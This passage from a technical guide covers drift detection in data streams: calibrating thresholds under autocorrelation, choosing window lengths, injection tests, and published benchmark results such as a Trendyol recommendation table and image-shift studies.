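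In autocorrelated data, each reading resembles the ones just before it. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9 and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, the variance of a window's mean is (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19 times as large as for independent readings. A window of 400 readings then estimates the mean only as precisely as 21 independent readings would. A t-test that assumes independence has a false alarm rate of about 65% at a nominal 5% level.

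Permutation tests have the same problem, because shuffling removes the dependence between consecutive observations. In *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014) ran a permutation MMD test at a 5% level. It raised false alarms 68% of the time when both samples came from a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm whose successive outputs are correlated, and more than 96% of the time on synthetic sounds.

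The wild bootstrap reduces these false alarms by replacing shuffling with random weights that vary slowly over time, so neighbouring readings get similar weights. It lowered the false alarm rate to between 6% and 11% for the Gibbs samples and to between 11% and 15% for the sounds, still above 5%. *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) also found that permutation false alarms rose with autocorrelation, while the wild bootstrap kept them within 5%. Shuffling whole blocks, such as days, is simpler, but each window must contain enough of them.

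### Calibrating on a stable period

Calibrating the threshold on real data from a stable period can account for overlap and autocorrelation together, provided the data stay in their original order and the windows and the interval between checks are the same as in operation. The calibrated threshold is the one that gives a tolerable number of alarms, counting each run of consecutive alarms as one. HDDDM's adaptive threshold also uses past values, but its settings do not correspond to a false alarm rate.

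Getting enough stable data is difficult. Three false alarms in three months are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 a month. Pullu and colleagues calibrated on 29 windows and acknowledge that this is too few to guarantee a 1% false alarm rate. All the checks also share one reference, so if it is unrepresentative by chance, every comparison is affected.

A strict threshold can make a detector miss most drift. *What Changed?* (2026) tuned several detectors that monitor a classifier's errors, aiming for no false alarms on simulated stable streams, and then tested them on other streams. After this tuning, Page–Hinkley missed every drift in the SEA streams. DDM raised false alarms at every setting tried.

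*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) found a similar conflict when monitoring a fixed classifier on real data. Thresholds set on shuffled data gave false alarm rates of 68% to 99% on two streams in their original order. Thresholds set on data in the original order removed the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no power. Autocorrelation explained only part of the problem, because the streams were also drifting in ways the experiment was not meant to detect. Calibrating on a period that already contains such drift works poorly, because the threshold has to be high enough that the drift doesn't trigger alarms.

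### Window length, delay and power

A longer window gives each check more power but takes longer to fill with new data. *Bootstrap-Calibrated Spectral Divergence Tests for Online Detection of Covariance Matrix Changes* (2026) turns this into a calculation. Choose a change worth detecting, and estimate the power π of a single window of k readings. If successive windows are independent, the number needed to detect the change with probability β is

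m = log(1 − β) / log(1 − π), rounded up

The best window length is the one with the smallest delay, k · m.

The next table applies this to a test of one feature's mean, with separate windows, a very large reference and one false alarm per 20,000 readings. Longer windows mean fewer checks, so each check can use a less strict level. The delay is the number of readings needed for a 90% chance of an alarm.

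| Window length | Power, shift of 0.3 standard deviations | Delay | Power, shift of 1 standard deviation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4% | 1,350 | 96% | 25 |
| 50 | 18% | 600 | Over 99% | 50 |
| 100 | 58% | 300 | Over 99% | 100 |
| 200 | 95% | 200 | Over 99% | 200 |
| 400 | Over 99% | 400 | Over 99% | 400 |

No single window length suits both shifts, which is a second reason to use two lengths. A window of 25 readings detects the large shift eight times as fast as a window of 200, but takes almost seven times as long to detect the small one.

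The size of the reference sample also limits power. With 400 reference readings, the standard error of the difference in means cannot fall below 0.05 standard deviations, however long the current window is. At a 5% level, the test therefore never reaches 80% power for shifts smaller than about 0.14 standard deviations. Ba derives a similar limit for categorical data.

### Significant changes that do not matter

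With very large windows, even harmless shifts become statistically significant. If each window holds a million readings, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations gives a t of about 7 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹². *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances* (2021) reports p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁰ in practical applications where a person inspecting the data would find no relevant drift. A stricter significance level is a poor solution, because the p-value for the same shift keeps falling as the windows grow.

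A better rule is to choose the smallest change anyone would act on, and to raise an alarm only when the whole confidence interval lies above it. In the earlier t-test example, the average temperature rose by 0.3 degrees, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.58. If changes below 0.2 degrees are harmless, this result doesn't justify an alarm, because the interval extends below 0.2. With 4,000 readings per window, the same rise has an interval from 0.21 to 0.39, which does justify an alarm.

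For a kernel test, the minimum can be the squared MMD of the smallest change that matters. In the earlier example of a correlation that changes sign, a minimum of 0.02 would exclude the flip from +0.2 to −0.2 but not from +0.5 to −0.5. The bandwidth must stay fixed, because resetting it to the median distance for each comparison would change the scale of the squared MMD. With independent features, the same minimum would also exclude a shift of up to 0.43 standard deviations in one feature's mean. Such a shift may well matter, so the per-feature tests need their own minimums.

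Ba recommends reporting the p-value together with the estimated size of the change, its confidence interval and the categories that contribute most.

### Setting up the monitor

1. Choose a reference from a period when the process worked well. It should cover whole cycles, such as complete weeks, and be large enough to detect the smallest change that matters. Set aside another stable period for calibration.
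2. Choose two window lengths, a short one for large changes and a long one for small changes. To ignore a known cycle, make the long window a whole number of cycles. Compare short windows with reference data from the same hours or weekdays.
3. Run both detectors on the calibration period in its original order. For a range of thresholds, record how many separate alarms each detector raises per month.
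4. Decide how many false alarms a month the people who investigate them can handle, and divide that number between the two detectors. If the total is one a month, each gets one every two months. Choose the thresholds accordingly and add the minimum size of change.

If some labels can be obtained on request, a second test can check each alarm. In *Request-and-Reverify*, an alarm from an unlabelled test triggers a request for labels, and a test on the labelled data confirms or rejects the alarm. The unlabelled test can therefore use a more sensitive threshold, because a false alarm wastes only some labels. However, the labelled test cannot recover drift that the unlabelled test missed. One version of the method starts with per-feature KS tests, so drift that leaves every marginal unchanged would never trigger a request for labels.

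## Testing a detector on data with known drift

Calibration on stable data sets the false alarm rate but doesn't show which drifts the detector will catch. To test that, the operator can inject drift of a known kind and size into real data and count the alarms. Researchers have run many such tests, and sampling and thresholds often affected the results as much as the choice of statistic did.

### An injection test

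The test needs a stable stretch of data that played no part in setting the threshold. Cut it into windows exactly as in operation, and run the detector on three versions of each current window:

- **Unchanged.** The share of these windows that raise an alarm is the false alarm rate.
- **With a mean shift.** Add half a standard deviation to one feature. Any detector that compares means or marginals should find this, given enough data.
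- **With shuffled columns.** Put each column into its own random order, which changes the dependence between features and keeps every marginal.

The rates in this table are made-up examples of what may come out.

| Unchanged | Mean shift | Shuffled columns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5% | The detector works but compares only marginals |
| 5% | 90% | 85% | The detector also uses the dependence between features |
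| 5% | 10% | 5% | Too little data, too strict a threshold or an error in the code |
| 60% | 95% | 95% | The threshold or the sampling is wrong, so the other two rates mean little |

With 200 independent windows, 10 false alarms are compatible with a true false-alarm rate between 2.7% and 9.0%. Overlapping or autocorrelated windows carry less information, so the uncertainty is larger.

Shuffling each column separately destroys the time order as well as the dependence between columns. A fourth version of the data, with whole rows shuffled, removes the order but keeps the dependence. If the detector reacts to shuffled rows as often as to shuffled columns, it is responding to the change in order.

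Testing with shifts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, and with shuffles of 10%, 30% and 100% of the rows, shows how large a drift must be before the detector finds it. The intermediate sizes are needed because if a detector finds 95% of large drifts and none of the small ones, the smallest drift it can detect may be anywhere between the two.

Delay is measured by injecting drift from a random reading onward and counting the readings until the next alarm. The start should be random because real drift rarely begins at the edge of a window. If it begins halfway through a batch, the batch mean moves by only half the shift, and detecting half a shift takes four times as many readings. Any alarm before the start counts as false. The number of runs that never raise an alarm should be reported separately, since leaving them out makes an insensitive detector look fast. *Are Concept Drift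 Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* also judges detectors by how late they report drift and how many false alarms they raise.

A threshold derived from theory needs to be checked on held-out data, like any other threshold. Asadi set one that should have flagged 1% of normal readings. It flagged about 1% of held-out readings with up to 16 features, but 1.8% with 36 and 4.1% with 64.

The injection can also go wrong. Pullu and colleagues found that 148 of the 158 single-number columns in their table at Trendyol contained only zeros, including the ones they would naturally have chosen for the injection. They recommend first checking which columns vary. After injecting drift into the labels, they also checked that the share of altered labels matched the plan, that no label had changed before the intended start, and that the features looked the same before and after.

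### Twenty streams in which only the labelling rule changes

Pullu and colleagues first tested their detectors on 20 public streams from five families. In each stream, the rule for the labels changes three times while P(X) stays fixed. They compared the first half of each stream with the second half, including the true class as an extra column. Within each family, each test detected drift in either all of the streams or none of them.

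| Test | SEA | SINE | STAGGER | MIXED | Random Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel tests, projected KS, sliced Wasserstein | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| KS test on each column | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Four other one-column measures | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No feature's marginal distribution changes, so the per-column KS test's detections on SEA and STAGGER must come from the class column, unless they are false alarms. In those families, the new rule presumably makes one class more common. The usual versions of SINE and MIXED swap the labels of two classes that are about equally common, so the class column hardly changes either. These two families resemble the two classes that swap diagonals on a cross, and they are the only families here that come close to a moment-matched drift.

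The 100% recall of the joint tests on SINE and MIXED is therefore the most informative result in the table. Pullu and colleagues caution that class proportions may have contributed even there, and that only a run with shuffled labels, or with the features and the label tested separately, would show whether they did. But when they slid a window along the SINE streams, the p-value of the per-column KS test stayed near 1, which makes a change in class proportions unlikely in those streams.

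The comparison of halves included no streams without drift, so it does not measure the false alarm rate. The sliding version partly makes up for this, because in the three families where the kernel test found every change, its p-value stayed high away from the changes.

Pullu and colleagues report a typical latency of one or two steps for these detections. This measures how precisely the scan locates the change. A live monitor would be slower, because the comparison centred on a change requires the 5,000 rows after it. Earlier comparisons, whose current windows contain some of the new rows, might detect the change before all 5,000 arrive.

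### The Trendyol injection

Pullu and colleagues ran their largest test on a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds Trendyol's recommendations. Each row pairs a product with a collection of products. They kept the ten columns that varied: three identifiers, the size of the collection, three similarity scores and three counts of matching content.

The table had no outcome column, so the test used a constructed label. The old rule sets the label to 1 if the image similarity is above zero (22% of rows), and the new rule sets it to 1 if the text similarity is above zero (45%). The rules disagree on 57% of rows.

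The drift replaced the old rule with the new one for some rows. It came in four forms (sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring) and two strengths. Pullu and colleagues report strength as the share of labels that changed over a whole scenario, which was 5% to 10% for strong drift and 0.3% to 0.6% for weak drift. Most of each scenario has no drift, so the share is higher where the drift is fully active, at about 26% for strong drift and 1.4% for weak drift.

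The rows were sorted into a stream and divided into 50 buckets of about 2.75 million rows, and each bucket was compared with a fixed reference. The table gives averages over all eight scenarios. The correlation is between a test's statistic and the size of the drift injected into each bucket, so it does not depend on the threshold.

| Test | Rows compared (reference / bucket) | Drifted buckets detected | False alarms | Correlation | Seconds per bucket |
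|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS test on each column | 10,000 / 20,000 | 100% | 100% | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Projected KS test | 10,000 / 20,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Exact MMD | Subsamples of 3,000 | 100% | 98.4% | −0.02 | 36.2 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 100,000 / 2.75 million | 48.2% | 10.0% | 0.42 | 5.5 |
| MMD with random Fourier features | 100,000 / 2.75 million | 40.2% | 3.2% | 0.43 | 2.7 |

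The averages for the last two tests combine success on strong drift with failure on weak drift. With strong drift, the Fourier-feature MMD detected 95% of drifted buckets for sudden drift, 83% for recurring drift and 71% for gradual drift, giving the average of 80.4% reported earlier. The correlation averaged 0.94. The sliced Wasserstein distance detected slightly more, 82.7%, but raised about three times as many false alarms. With weak drift, the Fourier-feature MMD detected nothing, and the sliced Wasserstein distance raised alarms about as often as without drift.

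The buckets are so large that even a quick detection means a long delay. In the sudden scenario, the one missed bucket was probably the first, in which only 9% of rows had drifted, so the alarm would have come about three million rows after the drift began. If the six buckets missed in each slow scenario were also the first six, the delay there was around 17 million rows.

Each scenario ran only once, with 21 drifted buckets and 29 without drift (12 and 38 for recurring drift). Detecting 20 of 21 drifted buckets is compatible with a true detection rate of 77% to 99%, and one false alarm in 29 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 0.6% to 17%. The differences between the two best tests are well within these ranges.

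### Why three tests raised alarms almost everywhere

The per-column KS test failed because of two identifier columns, which it treated as measurements. The product identifier had about 5.9 million distinct values, and the product owner identifier had about 183,000. The test also compared the first 10,000 rows of one table with the first 20,000 rows of each bucket, and the first rows of a table may not be typical of the rest. The KS statistic for the identifiers was about 0.20 in every bucket, with or without drift.

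With 11 columns and samples of this size, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.021, and the identifiers' statistics were nine times that. The label column's statistic was about 0.06 under drift, also well above the threshold, so the KS test would probably have detected strong drift without the identifiers. Pullu and colleagues did not rerun the test without them or with matched samples, so the study does not show which of the two faults mattered more.

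They suggest that the exact MMD did poorly because its bandwidth varied by a few percent from bucket to bucket. That could disturb the correlation, but it probably did not cause false alarms in 98% of buckets, since a permutation test stays valid with any bandwidth that does not depend on which window a reading came from. A simpler explanation is that the samples really did differ, as they did for the KS test. It is unclear why the statistic did not at least rise with strong drift, and the same code had reproduced published results on images.

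The Fourier-feature MMD ran on the same identifiers, and its reference was also just the first rows of a table. It avoided constant alarms because it was the only test with a threshold calibrated on this data. Its statistic averaged about 0.00006 in buckets without drift, but sampling noise should account for at most about 0.00001 with so many rows, so a permutation test would probably have flagged many of those buckets too. The study is therefore better evidence for calibrating thresholds than for choosing one statistic over another, especially since the three failed tests also received far fewer rows.

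Sliced Wasserstein distance has a related problem. Pullu and colleagues used it with a fixed threshold of 0.05 on both the Trendyol data and a set of images. It raised false alarms on about 10% of undrifted buckets in the Trendyol data and on 50% to 100% of undrifted comparisons in the image data.

### One unusual bucket

Bucket 25 contained no injected drift but stood out in all eight scenarios. Its collections were 19% larger than the reference average and its similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower, while the neighbouring buckets differed by less than 2%. Pullu and colleagues regard this as a real difference in the source data, but the bucket still counts as one false alarm per scenario, which accounts for the reported false alarm rate of 3.2%.

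Bucket 25 also set the threshold. Pullu and colleagues chose the 99th percentile of the statistic over 29 undrifted buckets, and with so few values this percentile depends almost entirely on the largest. The resulting threshold of 0.003 is about 50 times the usual level. They left recalibrating without bucket 25 to future work.

The failure on weak drift is therefore hard to interpret. Weak drift changes one eighteenth as many labels as strong drift, so its squared MMD is only about 1/324 as large and may be indistinguishable from ordinary differences between buckets at any threshold. The correlation of about −0.09 between the statistic and the weak drift doesn't explain the failure, because bucket 25 alone would produce a correlation of about −0.12 in the sudden scenario.

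The data contained ample evidence of the weak drift. Under the old rule, the label is 1 exactly when the image similarity is above zero. Once the weak drift is fully active, one row in 70 breaks that rule. A monitor that counted violations would then have had a 95% chance of finding one within about 210 rows, whereas the kernel test failed to detect the drift even with 2.75 million rows. Such a monitor requires knowing the rule, but many real tables contain relationships that someone could write down in the same way.

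Counting labels might also have detected the drift. Under the new rule, strong drift raises the share of positive labels from 22% to about 32%, and weak drift raises it by 0.6 percentage points. Even the smaller rise is more than four standard errors with this much data, though ordinary differences between buckets could be nearly as large. The injection therefore changed the label's marginal distribution, so the 80.4% detection rate is not evidence that the test can detect a moment-matched drift. The features did not change, so a test on X alone would have had no drift to detect.

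### Image benchmarks

In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton altered two standard image sets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and tested how well combinations of dimensionality reduction and two-sample tests detected the changes. This influential benchmark is now mainly of historical interest, but Pullu and colleagues reproduced part of it in 2026 to check their own code. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average.

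The next table gives the smallest number of images at which the median p-value fell below 0.05. Pullu and colleagues tried the KS test on up to 10,000 images and the exact kernel test on up to 1,000.

| Alteration | All images: KS test per pixel | All images: kernel test | A tenth of images: KS test per pixel | A tenth of images: kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 50 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Not reached |
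| Rotation, translation and zoom | 200 | 200 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Removal of one class | 10,000 | 500 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Transformation and removal together | 50 or fewer | 50 or fewer | 50 | 50 |
| Adversarial changes | Not reached | About 500 | Not reached | Not reached |

For the class removal, the fractions refer to how much of the class was taken out.

The per-pixel KS test matched or beat the kernel test on noise and transformations, even though it ignores dependence between pixels. These changes alter the distributions of hundreds of pixels at once, so the Bonferroni correction matters less. Removing a class changes the mixture of images more than it changes any single pixel's distribution, which favours the kernel test.

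Adversarial changes were the hardest to detect. The median p-values moved up and down as the samples grew, instead of falling steadily towards zero as they would with a detectable drift, but the kernel test's median reached about 0.02 when every image was altered. Its 7% detection rate on colour photographs represents one detection in 15 comparisons. The kernel test's rates for class removal, 60% on digits and 27% on photographs, also come from 15 comparisons each.

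### A cause that weakens

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested monitors on a drift with a plausible cause. Its data come from a survey of mental health in the technology industry, and the classifier predicts whether a respondent has sought treatment. The strongest predictor is whether mental health problems interfere with the respondent's work. The study fitted a causal model to the survey and used it to generate synthetic respondents.

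It then weakened the effect of work interference on treatment in 20 steps, until it was half its original size, as might happen if people came to see professional help as out of reach. Three kinds of monitor watched the data:

- The Jensen–Shannon divergence of each of the 22 input features, with an alarm if the largest exceeded 0.1.
- KS tests on individual features.
- The error made when five principal components reconstruct the inputs, with an alarm at three standard deviations above its mean.

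While precision fell below 0.70, the reconstruction error never raised an alarm, and the KS tests detected no change in the features the classifier relied on most. This is expected because treatment is the last variable in the causal model, so weakening a link into it leaves P(X) unchanged. A kernel test on the inputs would have missed the drift for the same reason.

The Jensen–Shannon monitor raised alarms in 14 of the 21 comparisons, starting when the link was only 5% weaker and precision was unaffected. The study attributes these alarms to sampling noise, which must be right because the inputs had not drifted. A monitor with so many false alarms is useless at that threshold. Repeated runs without drift would have revealed this, but the study had only one, which happened to raise no alarm.

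The KS tests on age show why it matters to include a comparison without drift. All 21 p-values, including the one from that comparison, were 0.23 or lower. Independent tests on identical distributions would almost never give p-values this consistently low. Either the model generated slightly wrong ages or all the comparisons used the same unrepresentative reference sample.

In a separate experiment, the study shuffled the work-interference column, which preserves its marginal distribution but breaks its link to the label and to the other features. With the column fully shuffled, precision dropped to 0.55, close to the 0.50 of random guessing. This moment-matched input drift did far more harm than halving the causal effect. The study did not run its monitors on the shuffled data. Its per-feature monitors could not have detected the drift, but a joint test might have, because the relationships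 between features changed.

How much precision falls depends heavily on which feature's effect weakens. The study repeated the simulation for the next four most important features, halving the effect of each, and precision never stayed below 0.70 long enough to count as a failure.

### Drift in the correlation alone

None of these injections was designed to compare detectors on drift that changes only the dependence between features. Hinder and colleagues made that comparison in their survey, using normally distributed features whose covariance changes sign and overlapping squares that rotate by 90 degrees. The per-feature KS test performed close to chance on both, as described in the section on building such drifts.

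The drift was placed at a random point in each stream, and the stream was cut into overlapping windows of 150 or 250 readings. Each two-sample test split its window in the middle, regardless of where the drift was. Each detector's score was its AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. But a detector with a high AUC can still raise constant false alarms if its user sets the threshold badly, as happened at Trendyol.

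The default drift was weak. It changed the correlation between the two features from 0.125 to −0.125 or the reverse. Comparing two halves of 125 readings each gives a t-statistic of only about 2 for the product of the features, even if the split falls exactly on the change. Modest results from the general-purpose tests are therefore expected, and the comparison shows which detectors are most sensitive to drift near the limit of what they can detect.

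ShapeDD was usually the best detector that worked in real time. It runs the same kernel two-sample test as the plain MMD detector but chooses where to split the data. It slides two adjacent windows along the stream and tracks the MMD between them. When the windows pass an abrupt change, the MMD rises to a peak and falls again in a predictable shape, and ShapeDD tests only where it finds that shape. This places the split at the change and leaves far fewer tests to correct for. The shape disappears if drift is gradual or several changes follow in quick succession.

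Hinder and colleagues added features of pure noise to data with and without drift and compared the detectors' p-values. As the number of features grew, the MMD's p-values rose on data with drift, so it missed more drifts. The KS test's smallest p-value fell on data without drift, so it raised more false alarms unless the user corrected for the number of features. Measuring only power would not reveal these false alarms.

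Hinder and colleagues also tested detectors that fit an anomaly or density model to old data and check whether it fits new readings worse. These did so poorly that the researchers quadrupled the default drift to get usable results, and they advise against such detectors for monitoring.

The main weakness of this comparison is its simplicity. All three data sets have two drifting features and abrupt changes, and Hinder and colleagues describe their results as first guidelines. The comparison is still the clearest experimental evidence here on moment-matched drift, because its design prevents detectors from using the marginal distributions to find the drift.

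### Real streams

In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) used real streams instead of artificial data. They examined ten detectors that need no labels and tested seven of them on eleven streams, leaving out three that were too slow or depended too much on chance. They singled out three detectors, including D3, a classifier-based detector that was among the seven tested.

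D3's default classifier, logistic regression, had failed on the survey's data in which only correlations changed. If D3 used this classifier on the real streams, its success there would suggest that much of their drift changed the means of some features. This evidence is weak because in most real streams nobody knows exactly when or how the distribution changed.

The Trendyol data contain one documented natural change. In bucket 25, the average of every feature that Pullu and colleagues examined had shifted, so per-feature monitoring could have found the change. But one bucket in one table is little evidence about drift in general, and they noticed this bucket because its statistic was already unusually high.

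None of these studies measures how often real drift leaves the marginals alone. Incident records would be a poor source for an estimate, because an organisation that monitors only marginals has no alarms for the drifts it misses. An operator with archived data can make a rough estimate:

1. Run per-feature tests and a joint test over the archive, each with a threshold calibrated on a stable period.
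2. Collect the windows in which only the joint test raises an alarm.
3. In each of these windows and in the reference, replace every value by its rank within its own window, as a share between 0 and 1. This removes differences between the marginals.
4. Run the joint test again on the ranks, with a newly calibrated threshold.

If the alarm persists, the dependence between features has changed, and any change in the marginals was too small for the per-feature tests to detect. If it disappears, many small changes in the marginals probably caused it, although using ranks may also have made a change in dependence harder to detect. The share of all alarms that persist is a minimum estimate for that archive because the joint test also misses some drifts.
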